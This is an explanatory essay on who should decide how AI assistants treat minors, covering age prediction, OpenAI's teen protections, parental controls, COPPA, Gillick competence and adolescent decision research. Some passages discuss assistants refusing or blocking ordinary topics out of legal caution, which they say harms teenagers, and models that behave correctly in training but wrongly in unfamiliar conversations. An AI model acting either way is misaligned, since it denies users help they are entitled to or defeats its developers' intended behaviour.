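# Whose risk judgments should set how AI assistants behave toward minors

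## How an AI assistant comes to treat a user as a minor

AI assistants are programs such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude that answer questions and converse in ordinary language. Some of the companies that run them give a different service to users they take to be minors, meaning people under 18. A minor may get a more cautious answer about dieting, no romantic roleplay, reminders to take a break and, in a few situations, an alert sent to a guardian (a parent or other adult legally responsible for the minor). Different people and bodies decide which topics call for such treatment, how dangerous each topic is, and what the assistant should then do. They make these decisions at several stages, from the terms of use to the reply on the screen, and the law affects every stage.

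### Who uses chatbots, and for what

Most minors in Britain who go online now use chatbots. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, surveyed 2,004 people aged 8 to 17 and their parents in August and September 2026, and published the results in November as *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026). *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026), a summary by the Irish online-safety education group Children of the Digital Age, reports that 81% of internet users in that age range had used one in the previous six months. Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK* gives the same 81% for ages 11 to 17, so use among the youngest may be lower. The comparable figure for adults is 64%. Of the young users, 35% open a chatbot every day, 53% have used one for schoolwork, and 9% have used one for company or someone to talk to.

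The newest comparable American survey is *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), for which the family-media nonprofit Common Sense Media polled 1,204 people aged 9 to 17 in March 2026. Of these, 67% had used a chatbot. Among those who used AI of any kind, 57% had asked it about their health or body, and 37% had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it. The share who had asked about their health or body rose from 42% at ages 9 to 12 to 75% at ages 16 and 17. Most respondents would take a health question to a trusted adult first, but 12% would go to a chatbot first, as would 27% of daily AI users.

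Ofcom's 9% and Common Sense Media's 37% differ mostly because the two surveys asked different things. A teenager who asks a chatbot why a friend has gone quiet has discussed a personal problem, but might never describe that as seeking company. Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI*, a survey of 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 in autumn 2025, asked instead about emotional support or advice, and found that 12% of all teenagers had got it from a chatbot. Since 64% used chatbots, that is roughly 19% of users. Personal use is therefore a minority habit on every measure, though within a very large group, and none of these percentages measures harm.

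### The three parts of a risk judgment

A hypothetical 15-year-old girl vents to ChatGPT one evening about a fight with her best friend. A few messages later, she asks how to lose weight fast.

Whether that second message is a problem depends on a risk judgment, which is a view of how likely a harm is, how bad it would be, and what should be done about it. People can agree on one of these and differ on another. The girl's mother and a classmate might both think an eating disorder would be terrible but disagree about how likely she is to have one. The classmate knows that she rows and has a weigh-in on Saturday, and thinks it very unlikely, while the mother has noticed skipped dinners and thinks it very likely.

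A doctor who shares the mother's view of both likelihood and severity may still disagree with her about the response. The mother wants a message on her phone, while the doctor would prefer the assistant to give ordinary advice about food and ask the girl how she is eating, because a flat refusal might send her to a worse source. Asking all three how worried they are would not reveal this disagreement, because a single rating of worry combines likelihood and severity and leaves out the response.

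### Getting in, and looking like a minor

Companies first set a minimum age in their terms of use. *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* (2026), a study of how chatbots restrict access by age, lists ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity as services that bar children under 13. OpenAI's terms also require ChatGPT users under 18 to have a guardian's permission and make the guardian legally responsible for what the minor does there, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks terms of use. Anthropic sets the minimum age for Claude at 18, The Verge Today reports, and Character.AI, whose users talk with invented characters, announced a ban on under-18s in 2025 (Fortune, 2025).

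A 15-year-old may use ChatGPT if a guardian agrees, but may not use Claude at all. In setting these rules, each developer (the company that trains the model) has made a risk judgment for everyone of that age at once. ChatGPT's rule gives the guardian a say on paper, but age rules may have less effect in practice. Common Sense Media found that 58% of the 9- to 12-year-olds it polled had used a chatbot, although the best-known services exclude them. This is partly because some chatbots work without an account, so nobody has to state an age.

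A 15-year-old and a 35-year-old can type the same sentence, so an assistant needs other evidence of age. ChatGPT uses three kinds: the age a user gives, an age the user has proved, and an age predicted from how someone uses the account. If any of these indicates that an eligible user is under 18, OpenAI places the account in ChatGPT for Teens, a version for ages 13 to 17 that it launched in August 2026. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* (2026) reports that OpenAI admits its automated systems can make mistakes.

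Those mistakes are either misses or false alarms. A miss is a failure to act on a real risk, or the treatment of a minor as an adult. If the girl entered a false birth year at sign-up and nothing else about her account suggests she is a minor, she gets the adult version, without anything OpenAI has written for teenagers. A false alarm is a protective step taken where there was no risk, or the treatment of an adult as a minor. For example, a 40-year-old maths tutor who spends every evening on quadratic equations might be placed in the teen version. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* says he can leave it by sending a live selfie or a government ID to Persona, the outside firm that checks ages for OpenAI.

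The developer has to set a threshold for the estimated probability that a user is a minor, above which the system applies the protections. A lower threshold protects more teenagers, but it usually also restricts more adults, such as tutors, whom the system mistakes for minors. According to *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025), OpenAI defaults to the under-18 version when it lacks confidence about someone's age. It evidently considers inconveniencing an adult the less serious mistake.

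Guardians have surprisingly little power to correct a mistake about age. Suppose ChatGPT wrongly concludes that the girl has turned 18. About a week before the protections end, it warns her and any guardian whose account she has linked to hers. But OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18* makes clear that only she can prove her age. Her mother can only ask her to, and the girl may not want the mistake corrected.

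### What the developer intends, and what the model does

Once the account counts as a minor's, the content of the reply depends first on a model specification, a developer's written account of how it wants its AI model to behave. OpenAI calls its own the Model Spec. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI explains that the document ranks instructions by authority. Users cannot override its hard rules, but they can change defaults, such as tone or length, by asking. OpenAI describes the Under-18 Principles, the part of the Model Spec on users aged 13 to 17, alongside the hard rules. This suggests that the girl cannot turn the principles off by asking ChatGPT to talk to her like an adult.

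Under this text, her request for fast weight loss should bring a safer alternative and encouragement to talk to someone she trusts offline, because body image and disordered eating are on OpenAI's list of higher-risk areas. Quarrels with friends are not on the list, but OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) says the assistant should not encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. ChatGPT may therefore hear her out about the quarrel, but it should not present itself as a friend who would never treat her that way.

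The judgment of developers and their expert advisers is most visible here. OpenAI's staff drafted the principles, and the American Psychological Association reviewed an early version. The principles reflect all three parts of a risk judgment, but a reader sees mainly the third. Including a topic on the list implies that somebody thought the harm likely enough and bad enough to matter, but the list does not specify how likely or how bad.

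A written rule affects an assistant's behaviour only through training and filters. In training, the developer adjusts the model with examples and feedback until its replies mostly follow the specification. OpenAI acknowledges that they do not always follow it. The company usually writes the Model Spec for a point between the present and three months ahead, so training may lag behind the text. Training can also instil the wrong behaviour by accident, and it cannot cover every situation users bring. Even a model that gives the right replies in training may do so for the wrong reasons and then respond wrongly in an unfamiliar conversation.

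Developers therefore put other safeguards around the model. Filters are separate programs that check what a user writes, or what the model is about to reply, and block or redirect some of it. OpenAI also publishes ready-made teen safety policies for other companies that build on AI models. Developers also test a model before releasing it. OpenAI describes its tests in documents called system cards, which since August 2026 have included results for under-18 cases, including some about eating disorders.

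Small technical choices at this link involve hidden risk judgments. Someone has to decide which example replies count as promoting unhealthy dieting and how sure a filter must be before it steps in. "How do I lose weight fast?" is an ordinary question for a chatbot, but in the girl's conversation it follows an hour about losing her best friend and may mean something else. A filter that scores each message separately cannot detect the difference. For this reason, Children of the Digital Age argues that safety tests should cover long conversations as well as single replies.

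### What a guardian can change, and what the law requires

Parental controls are settings that let a guardian limit, adjust or receive alerts about a minor's use of a service. In ChatGPT, they work only after the guardian and the teenager both agree to link their accounts, and either can unlink them at any time. A linked guardian can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and change selected settings, but cannot read the teenager's conversations. According to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, one of those settings, which reduces sensitive content, is on by default.

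The girl's mother can receive an alert only if their accounts are linked. If they are, she may receive one in a limited set of high-risk situations, and in August 2026 OpenAI said it was adding alerts related to eating disorders. OpenAI decides what triggers an alert, and a single question about losing weight probably would not. The mother's own estimate of the danger, including what she makes of the skipped dinners, has no effect on that decision. She can still talk to her daughter, though 44% of the minors in Common Sense Media's survey said that no parent or guardian had ever talked with them about using AI safely.

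The daughter's judgment also affects how the assistant treats her. She chose which birth date to give, she can refuse or end the link, and she decides what to tell the assistant.

The law affects several steps in this process. The minimum age of 13 matches COPPA, the US law on collecting personal data from children under that age. European countries set their own ages of digital consent, some of them higher. The UK also has the Children's Code, a set of data-protection standards for online services that minors are likely to use. Ofcom said in its *Transparency notice* (2026) that it is researching AI chatbots in connection with its duties under a separate British law, the Online Safety Act. Several US states went further in 2025 and 2026 by passing laws about what a chatbot may say to a minor.

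A legislature that writes such a law must first decide which products it covers. A law limited to products sold as companions would not cover the girl, who is using a general assistant, perhaps the one that helped with her chemistry homework. Many people think first of companion chatbots, which are AI systems built or used for ongoing social, emotional or romantic conversation. In the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026), a legislative commission concluded that separating companion products from general chatbots that people use for companionship makes little sense as policy, because the risks come from the underlying technology and design.

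### The five claimants

Guardians claim authority over how an assistant treats a minor because they are responsible for the minor's welfare and know the minor's home life, history and habits, such as skipping dinner. Teenagers claim it because they are the ones in the conversation, know what they meant by a question, and live with the consequences of a bad answer or a refusal. Developers, advised by psychologists, doctors and other experts, write the specification and can observe how a model behaves across very many users. Regulators have public authority to set a common standard for all services and check whether companies meet it. Elected legislatures can turn a risk judgment into a duty or prohibition that binds all of these other groups.

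## The case for guardians, and the US children's privacy law COPPA

People who want guardians to decide how an AI assistant treats a minor usually start from the fact that guardians know more about the child than developers do. A mother may know that her 15-year-old daughter was treated for an eating disorder last spring, or that a question about calories comes from biology homework. The developer has only the question and whatever else the girl has typed.

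### Why guardians should decide

Ambrose (2026) makes this argument at length in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US technology-policy think tank. Ambrose writes that parents may be better placed than lawmakers to choose a chatbot because they know how mature their child is, how closely an adult supervises, and what the child wants the chatbot for. The same kind of feature may help one child and harm another. A learning companion that celebrates an A on a test may encourage a nervous pupil, while one that turns "sad" whenever a child misses a day may keep a lonely child chatting past bedtime.

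Ambrose would turn this into policy with a "child flag", an optional setting in the operating system of a phone or computer. A guardian would mark a minor's device once, and apps with age-restricted content would have to check for the flag and block that content. Guardians could also adjust each chatbot's time limits, privacy settings, content filters and even how much it flatters the user. Ambrose opposes age checks for all users, bans for minors and government time limits, partly because a legislature has to set the same rules for every family. Reasonable people disagree, for example, about whether a conversation about sexual orientation is a "sexual conversation", and a company that fears a lawsuit may block the whole subject. But Ambrose does not leave everything to guardians, and approves of state laws that make chatbots refer suicidal users to crisis services.

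Guardians also have a legal duty to look after a minor, and OpenAI's terms make them responsible for what the minor does on ChatGPT. On this view, a company that makes guardians responsible should also give them the information and power to meet that responsibility.

Families also have different values, and often no expert can settle what a good upbringing is. One father may be content for his son to ask a chatbot about sex education, while another wants the chatbot to teach only maths. *Child Safety Through Parental Authority*, a paper from the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, proposes custodial accounts that would accommodate both. A minor's account would link to a guardian's by default, and the guardian would choose how much to see, from weekly summaries to immediate alerts. The guardian could set the filters by typing an instruction in plain language, such as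 to keep every conversation at the level of a PG-13 film. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, adds a constitutional argument, noting that American courts treated parental tools as a less restrictive alternative to regulation when they blocked earlier online-safety laws on free-speech grounds.

Evidence that guardians often misjudge the risks to their own children would damage the argument from knowledge much more than the argument from authority, since people can sometimes be wrong and still have the right to raise their children. The America First Policy Institute says explicitly that its case depends only on the principle that parents should decide, not on where anyone sets a safety threshold.

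The institute's main example is a Texas lawsuit against Character.AI on behalf of a 17-year-old known as J.F. His parents had banned social media at home and set Apple's controls to block any app rated above 12+. Character.AI had a 12+ rating in the App Store, so J.F. could download it at 15 without their knowledge. His parents noticed he had stopped talking and lost weight, searched his phone, found nothing, and discovered the chatbot only months later. The complaint in a second case, over the death of 16-year-old Adam Raine, alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged more than 300 of his messages as self-harm content and that no alert reached his parents.

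These are allegations, and court cases cannot show how common such failures are. If J.F.'s story is accurate, it only partly supports the case for guardians. His parents saw that something was wrong long before any company acted, but they could not find the cause because they were relying on an app rating and controls that did not work as they expected.

### What COPPA requires

American law already reserves one decision for guardians. Under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), a company generally needs permission from a parent or legal guardian before it collects, uses or discloses personal information from a child under 13. Congress passed COPPA in 1998 and told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, to write the detailed rule. That rule took effect in April 2000, and the FTC revised it in 2013 and 2025.

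Suppose the girl who asked ChatGPT about losing weight has a brother of 11, who wants to use a homework chatbot. The rule's current text, in eCFR's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule (COPPA Rule)*, applies to him in either of two situations:

- The service is directed to children. The FTC judges this from evidence such as the subject matter, animated characters, music, advertising, marketing plans and who actually uses the service. A cartoon owl that sets spelling quizzes would almost certainly qualify.
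- The service is for a general audience, but the company has "actual knowledge" that it is collecting data from a child, perhaps because the boy has typed in his age.

Some services appeal to children without treating them as the main audience. These "mixed audience" services may ask visitors their age and apply COPPA only to those they identify as under 13. They must ask neutrally, without pre-filling an adult birth year or hinting that older visitors would get more. A service aimed mainly at children must treat every visitor as a child.

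Once COPPA applies, the company must send a parent a notice of what data it wants to collect, how it will use the data and who else will receive it. It must then get verifiable parental consent, which means taking reasonable steps to confirm that a parent has agreed. The methods listed in the rule include a signed form, a card payment, and a telephone or video call with trained staff. The company can also check a government ID against a database, match a parent's face to a photo ID, or set a quiz that a 12-year-old in the same household could not reasonably answer. If the company does not disclose the child's data to others, an email or text message with a further confirmation is enough.

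These methods check who is consenting, but not whether that person has read the notice or thought about the risk, and a credit card is weak evidence that its holder is the child's parent. The methods are also inconvenient. The FTC's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025), which explains the latest amendments, discusses a comment from an industry compliance programme that found at most 11% of parents used the card method when they knew the company would refund the charge. The FTC has since dropped the requirement to charge the card, expecting more parents to use the method as a result.

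A parent who has consented can later review the child's data, have it deleted and forbid further collection, although the company may then end the service. These rights could give parents considerable power over a chatbot, because personal information includes anything about a child that a company collects from the child and combines with an identifier, such as a name or telephone number, which seems to cover much of a stored conversation. The boy's mother may therefore have a legal right to read his chats, although OpenAI's parental controls do not let her read his sister's.

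### The 2025 amendments and AI training

The amendments took effect on 23 June 2025, and companies had until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of them. The amendments added biometric identifiers, such as voiceprints and faceprints, to the definition of personal information. The most important change for AI concerns data that a company shares with others.

A company must now obtain separate consent before disclosing a child's data to a third party, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. When several commenters on the draft asked how this would apply to AI, the FTC answered that disclosures "to train or otherwise develop artificial intelligence technologies" are not integral.

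The boy's homework chatbot might run on another company's model. If that company uses his questions only to produce answers, the ordinary consent is probably enough. If it also receives them to train its next model, his mother must receive a second consent request, and he can keep using the service if she refuses.

This protection does not obviously cover a developer that trains its own model on its young users' conversations, because no third party is involved. The developer would still have to disclose the purpose and get a parent's consent, but it could apparently ask for consent to training and everything else in a single request.

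The amended rule also forbids companies to keep a child's data indefinitely. They need a written policy that gives the purpose of collecting the data, the business reason for keeping it and a date for deleting it. Data counts as deleted under the rule when the company can no longer retrieve it in the normal course of business. This definition is simple enough to apply to a stored chat, but much harder to apply to a model already trained on that chat.

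### Where COPPA stops

COPPA governs how companies handle children's data, not what chatbots tell children. If a boy's mother consents to the collection of his data, a chatbot can give him terrible advice about dieting without breaching COPPA.

An abandoned proposal from 2024 shows how hard it is to extend the law. The FTC wanted to stop companies from using one exception to parental consent to send children messages that would "encourage or prompt use" of a service. Most commenters opposed the idea. Some argued that it went beyond the statute, and some companies argued that it would violate free speech. The rule now in force has no such restriction, even though the proposal covered only reminders to return to a service, not the content of conversations.

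The FTC's enforcement has followed the same boundary. CBS News' *TikTok to pay $400 million to settle claims* (2026) covers the largest recent case, which the Justice Department brought in 2024. MediaPost's *TikTok, DOJ Settle Children's Privacy Charges For $400M* (2026) reports that TikTok was accused of letting children aged 12 and under bypass a "Kids Mode" that would have restricted data collection. The terms were still uncertain a month later, when a federal judge refused on 21 September to approve a settlement that would have cancelled an earlier agreement between TikTok and the FTC, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects FTC-TikTok Settlement Over Children's Privacy* (2026).

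Disney agreed to pay $10 million to settle allegations that it failed to label YouTube videos as made for children and so allowed viewers' data to be collected without their parents' consent. The FTC says a judge approved the settlement in December 2025. The government did not have to show in either case that anything a child watched was harmful.

*FTC Announces Children's Privacy Enforcements and Launches AI Chatbot Inquiry* (Cunningham, Acheson and Witt, 2025) describes an inquiry that the FTC opened in September 2025 into the effects of companion chatbots on children and teenagers. The agency used a different power for this inquiry, section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it demand information from companies without accusing them of breaking the law.

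COPPA's protection also ends on a child's thirteenth birthday, so it doesn't help the 15-year-old's mother. The CHATBOT Act, which Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz introduced in April 2026, would require family accounts for children under 13 who use AI chatbots, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *CHATBOT Act One Pager* (2026). The EFF, a digital-rights group, objects that the bill would also extend verifiable parental consent to older teenagers. That procedure wasn't designed for 17-year-olds, who may have good reasons to ask a question privately.

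The actual-knowledge test can also reward a company for not asking users their age. A company that runs a general-purpose chatbot has no COPPA duties towards a user whose age it never learns. If it asks, and an 11-year-old answers honestly, it must contact a parent or stop collecting the child's data. Many companies with well-known chatbots avoid this procedure by excluding under-13s in their terms of use. Many children use the chatbots anyway, so their guardians may never get to make the decision that Congress wrote COPPA to give them.

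FTC chair Andrew Ferguson has asked Congress to remove the actual-knowledge exception, according to The Record's *FTC chair implores Congress to strengthen children's privacy law*. The FTC cannot remove it alone because the exception is in the statute.

The FTC has tried to make asking visitors' ages less risky, however. A selfie is personal information, so a service that takes one to check whether a visitor is 11 may break COPPA before it gets the result. In its February 2026 COPPA enforcement policy statement, the FTC promised not to bring cases against general and mixed-audience services over data they collect only to establish age. To qualify, a service must use the data for nothing else, protect it, delete it promptly, explain the practice in its privacy policy, choose a method that is likely to be reasonably accurate, and comply with the rest of COPPA.

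In IAPP's *FTC policy statement signals COPPA enforcement flexibility around age verification practices*, Julie Dawson of Yoti, a company that sells age checks, hopes that 2026 will be the year the "actual knowledge" paradox "begins to unwind". That seems optimistic. The FTC has removed a legal risk of checking ages, but a company that discovers a user is 11 still takes on all the duties that come with knowing. Not asking is therefore still less burdensome, at least where no other law requires an age check.

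### Parental controls

Parental controls apply the same idea within a product. Under COPPA, a guardian makes one decision about data, usually at the start, while parental controls let guardians make many smaller decisions over several years, including the teenage years, which COPPA doesn't cover.

A guardian and a teenager who link their ChatGPT accounts can use Quiet Hours, when the assistant is unavailable, and Study Hours, when OpenAI turns on a mode that guides a student through a problem with questions instead of giving the answer. According to TechRepublic, the guardian can also manage voice conversations, image generation, saved memories and whether OpenAI may use the chats to improve its models. A change may not take effect immediately, and some changes apply only to new conversations, so a feature the guardian turns off may still work in a chat the teenager already has open.

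TechRepublic reports that the Family Online Safety Institute, a nonprofit, found a similar problem in November 2025 when it tested an earlier version of OpenAI's controls with a simulated teenager's account. The institute found delays in enforcing settings, weak age checks, exposure to risky content and purchases inside the chat. OpenAI has since launched ChatGPT for Teens, so these results do not show how well the current controls work.

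The hardest choice is what a guardian should see. OpenAI sends alerts only in limited high-risk situations and limits what they reveal, so a mother might learn that her daughter is in danger without reading her messages. The America First Policy Institute wants guardians to receive much more, including alerts for words such as "depression", "anxiety", "sex" and "murder". These alerts would identify some teenagers in real trouble, but an essay on *Macbeth* would also trigger them. A guardian who gets several false alarms a week may stop opening the alerts.

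OpenAI's approach has the opposite weakness, since guardians can use what they know about the child only after they receive an alert. It is also unclear whether closer monitoring would prevent harm, because there is little research on parental controls.

Few families use the parental tools built into apps. *Online Safety Controls* (2026), a background paper by staff of the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee for a March hearing, gives figures for several services. On Discord and Snapchat, fewer than 1% of minors had a parent who used the monitoring tools. On Instagram, fewer than 10% of teenagers' accounts had supervision turned on by the end of 2022. Controls on the device itself are more common. In a 2025 survey, 47% of parents used screen-time controls on phones, 46% used controls on desktop computers and 35% used controls on game consoles.

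None of these figures covers chatbots, and some are several years old. They suggest that many guardians will set up a phone once but will not repeat the work for every app. The committee's paper gives a good reason for this, which is that teenagers use about 40 apps on average, each with its own settings, and companies often make those settings hard to find. The psychologist Jean Twenge, who writes about teenagers and technology, called setting up the controls on a Mac "a day-long exercise in frustration". Families with more money and education are also better able to manage these controls. ChatGPT's controls might do better than Instagram's because OpenAI has publicised them, or worse because the teenager has to agree to the link.

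### Guardians who are absent, uninformed or dangerous

Low uptake of parental controls is a problem for the view that guardians should decide. Some guardians have never heard of the controls, and others work nights or cannot read the language of the settings. In these families, leaving the decision to guardians can mean that nobody makes it. The minors who most need an attentive adult may also be the least likely to have one who links an account.

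A few guardians are a danger to the children in their care. A teenager might ask a chatbot what to do about a violent father, or whether it is safe to tell a hostile family that he is gay. Ambrose concedes the point when criticising the CHATBOT Act, which would require logs of children's conversations. Ambrose argues that these logs carry serious risks for children whose parents do not have their best interests in mind, and for older teenagers who need more autonomy. COPPA makes little allowance for dangerous guardians. To protect a child's safety, a company may collect the child's contact details without prior consent, but the eCFR text still requires it to make reasonable efforts to notify a parent.

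Defenders of parental authority can reply that strong defaults cover these cases. The assistant would start with protections suited to most minors, and a guardian who knew their child needed something different could adjust them. OpenAI already works roughly this way. Its teen protections, which include safer handling of self-harm and dieting, apply even if no one has linked an account, and a guardian can add to them.

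This is a good answer for absent and uninformed guardians, but it helps with dangerous ones only if there are some defaults they cannot change. The violent father must not be able to turn off advice about where to get help, and he should not be alerted when his son asks for it. Such limits are compatible with Ambrose's position, which already includes crisis referrals as a matter of law. The America First Policy Institute would find them harder to accept, since it wants parents to have the final say.

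Defaults also shift much of the decision away from guardians. If uptake of chatbot controls is similar to Instagram's, more than nine in ten teenagers will get the default settings. Whoever chooses those settings has to decide how cautious to be about dieting, sex or self-harm without knowing any of the families.

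## The case for teenagers' own judgment

The 15-year-old who asked ChatGPT about losing weight probably wants a straight answer and no message to her mother. Her view may deserve consideration because her rights grow as she matures, and because she knows things about the conversation that her mother and OpenAI do not.

### Rights that grow with age

The argument from rights usually starts with the United Nations' 1989 *Convention on the Rights of the Child*. Article 5 requires governments to respect the role of parents and other guardians in guiding a child, but the guidance must be "consistent with the evolving capacities of the child". Under this principle, adults should direct a minor less as the minor becomes able to decide. The girl's mother therefore still has a protected role, though a smaller one than when her daughter was eight.

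*The Convention on the Rights of the Child*, a plain-language summary from the Swedish children's organisation Unga Örnar, explains that Article 12 gives children who can form their own views the right to express them on everything that affects them. Adults must take the child's age and maturity into account when they consider those views, and they may still decide against what a 13-year-old wants.

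The Convention binds governments, so the girl cannot use it to demand anything from OpenAI, and the United States has never ratified it. But in *General comment No. 25* (2021), the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child, the expert body that monitors the treaty, advises governments on what to require of digital services. The comment drew on a consultation with 709 children in 28 countries. It interprets the treaty but has no legal force of its own.

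The committee wants companies to consult children when they develop products. It says filters should stop only harmful material, and children should be told why a restriction exists in language they can understand. Any monitoring by parents should fit the risk and the child's capacities, because careless monitoring may stop a child from contacting a helpline or looking up something sensitive. The committee also wants children to have confidential access to reliable health information, and would exempt online counselling services from parental consent requirements.

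That exemption suits a children's helpline better than it suits ChatGPT. The committee expects trained people to provide health services under regulated oversight, and a general assistant does not obviously meet either condition. A developer that relied on the exemption to keep teenagers' chats private would have to explain why those standards did not apply.

### The Gillick test

In the 1980s, English judges had to decide when a doctor may treat a minor without telling her parents. The UK health department had issued guidance that let doctors, in exceptional cases, prescribe contraception to girls under 16 without parental consent. Victoria Gillick, who had five daughters under that age, asked the courts to declare the guidance unlawful. She won in the Court of Appeal but lost by three votes to two in the House of Lords, then the country's highest court.

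In the House of Lords case *Gillick v West Norfolk and Wisbech Area Health Authority and another* (1985), Lord Scarman held that a parent's right to decide about treatment ends when a child under 16 can "understand fully what is proposed". He set a high standard for contraception. Besides understanding how the pill works, a girl must be mature enough to consider her relationship with her parents, the emotional impact of pregnancy and the health risks of having sex at her age.

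Lord Fraser set out five conditions under which a doctor could give a girl contraceptive advice or treatment without her parents' consent or knowledge:

- The girl understands the advice.
- The doctor cannot persuade her to tell her parents, or to let the doctor tell them.
- She is very likely to have sex with or without contraception.
- Her physical or mental health is likely to suffer without the advice or treatment.
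- Her best interests require the doctor to go ahead without parental consent.

Lord Fraser wrote that parents are the best judges of a child's welfare in the overwhelming majority of cases, and both judges expected treatment without the parents' knowledge to be unusual. But they also held that parental rights exist for the child's benefit. Lord Fraser also gave a practical reason for confidentiality, that some girls would not seek advice without it. This reason applies even to a girl who is not especially mature, since she can also become pregnant.

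Doctors now use the test well beyond contraception. The MDU, which gives British doctors legal support, explains in its guidance *Gillick competence* that doctors assess each child individually for each decision. A 14-year-old may therefore be competent to agree to one treatment but not another.

### Mature minors in the United States

American law has a similar idea, the mature-minor doctrine, but it varies by state. Reckess, in *Adolescent Decision-Making in Health Care* (2025), quotes the Illinois Supreme Court's 1989 version, which lets a minor accept or refuse treatment if there is clear and convincing evidence that she appreciates the consequences and can exercise an adult's judgment. Reckess counts 17 states with some form of the doctrine, although three apply it only when a parent is unavailable or unwilling to consent.

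New York is not among the 17. In 1991 a court there ordered a 15-year-old boy with tumours in his chest to undergo diagnostic surgery that he had refused. The judge did not hold a hearing on whether the boy was mature enough to decide.

Most healthcare providers rarely apply the doctrine even where it exists, according to SchoolHouse Connection's *Minor Medical Consent Laws by State* (2025). Laws about particular kinds of care matter more. Many states let minors consent to some combination of contraception, treatment for sexually transmitted infections, mental health care and drug treatment. Reckess traces these laws to the 1960s, when policymakers recognised that young people might be more willing to seek care if their parents did not find out.

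Such laws may be a more useful model for an AI assistant than *Gillick*. Under many of them, doctors don't have to judge each patient's maturity, because the legislature has already chosen the subjects on which privacy seems likely to do more good than harm. A developer could write a similar list of subjects.

A minor's privacy can still fail in practice. KFF's *Minors' Ability to Consent to Contraception and Abortion Services* describes how insurers typically send parents a summary of the care a minor has received. Similarly, even if an assistant sends parents no alerts, they could read a teenager's conversations with it if she stays logged in on the family tablet.

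### Sex, health and abuse at home

Both doctrines concern medical care, while much of what a teenager asks an assistant for is information. A girl doesn't have to prove her maturity before she reads a leaflet about the pill, so there is little reason to make her prove it before ChatGPT explains the same facts. But *Gillick* covered a doctor's advice as well as prescriptions, and an assistant's answer becomes more like that advice as it becomes more personal. If she asks whether she should take the pill given her migraines, someone needs to judge what she understands and what else is going on.

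An assistant can ask her about these things but can't check the answers. It also lacks the safeguard Lord Scarman relied on, a profession that punishes doctors who abuse their discretion. *Gillick* therefore supports answering the general question, encouraging her to talk to a parent, and sending her to a clinic for individual advice, but it doesn't support an automatic alert.

Her question about losing weight fast is harder. Someone with an eating disorder may know a lot about calories and still be unable to judge the danger she is in. Under Lord Scarman's test, that inability would count against her competence to make this decision, even if she could consent to contraception. She may also be asking the assistant to drop a protection, which is more like refusing treatment than seeking it. Illinois lets mature minors refuse treatment, but the New York court overrode a refusal, and English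 lawyers still argue about whether competence includes a right to refuse. The case for letting her get help privately is therefore stronger than the case for giving her a crash diet on request.

A boy with a violent father may need privacy from him. The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child recognises that such privacy can be vital when parents are the threat, and Lord Scarman listed parental neglect among the situations in which a doctor might act without a parent. But the boy also needs another adult to know. A doctor who learned of the beatings would normally involve child-protection services, and an assistant that only promised to keep his secret would leave him as unsafe as before.

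### What teenagers know

Guardians know a minor's history, but they may know little about the conversation itself. A girl who rows knows that she has a weigh-in on Saturday, and she knows which questions she would never ask at home. Savanta's *Children's wellbeing online* (2026), a summary of research for the UK government that young people helped to produce, notes that many young people use AI for questions they are embarrassed to ask in class. Lord Fraser made much the same point in 1985 when he observed that teenagers are reluctant to confide in their parents about sex.

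She also suffers most of the harm from an overcautious response. A refusal does the developer very little harm, but the girl may turn to a forum where people trade fasting tips. An unwanted alert could lead to a row at home or the loss of her phone, and afterwards she might stop asking about anything important. A company worried about lawsuits has less reason to consider these harms, because nobody is likely to sue over a question that a teenager decided not to ask.

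However, someone can know what she meant without knowing where a diet will lead. The assistant also has to take her word for the context, and a girl who is hiding an eating disorder can also mention a weigh-in and has more reason to invent one. An 18-year-old quoted in the *Safer Internet Day 2026 Exec summary* (2026) said that sharing feelings anonymously with AI can help young people but can also be dangerous if those feelings put their safety at risk.

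### Calm decisions and emotional ones

How far a teenager's judgment can be trusted depends heavily on her state of mind. *Hot and Cool Executive Functions in Adolescence* (Poon, 2018) distinguishes "cool" mental processes, which involve logic and critical analysis, from "hot" ones, which are driven by emotion. The cool ones seem to mature first.

The review *Adolescent Brain Development and Progressive Legal Responsibility in the Latin American Context* describes two studies of people aged 10 to 30. In the first, which included more than 900 people, logical reasoning and memory matured by age 16, but self-control and thinking about the future did not fully mature until the twenties, especially when peers were present. The second, which included 5,404 people in 11 countries, showed a similar gap, with impulse control and resistance to peer influence still increasing in adulthood.

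Even preteens can decide well under good conditions. *Informed consent instead of assent is appropriate in children*, a 2015 paper, reports that children from about 11 were comparable to adults in deciding whether to take part in medical research. The children typically had information, time to think and a chance to talk to their parents. The paper also reports that decisions about treatment are more likely to be emotional when time is short or the risks are serious.

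A 2022 study, *Deliberative and Affective Risky Decisions in Teenagers*, used two versions of a card game. In the calm version, players decide in advance how many cards to turn over. In the emotional version, they turn cards one at a time and see each result before choosing whether to continue. The study suggests that teenagers with psychological symptoms may take excessive risks when emotions run high, because they have more trouble thinking analytically and planning a cautious strategy. These findings are associations, so they don't show that the symptoms cause the risk-taking.

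Laboratory results on self-control are also less clear than this account suggests. A 2025 systematic review, *The Effect of Pubertal Status on Self‐Regulation of Behavior and Executive Functions*, found patchy and inconsistent evidence. Because it examined puberty, it doesn't overturn the findings about age, but it is a reason not to derive a precise legal threshold from them.

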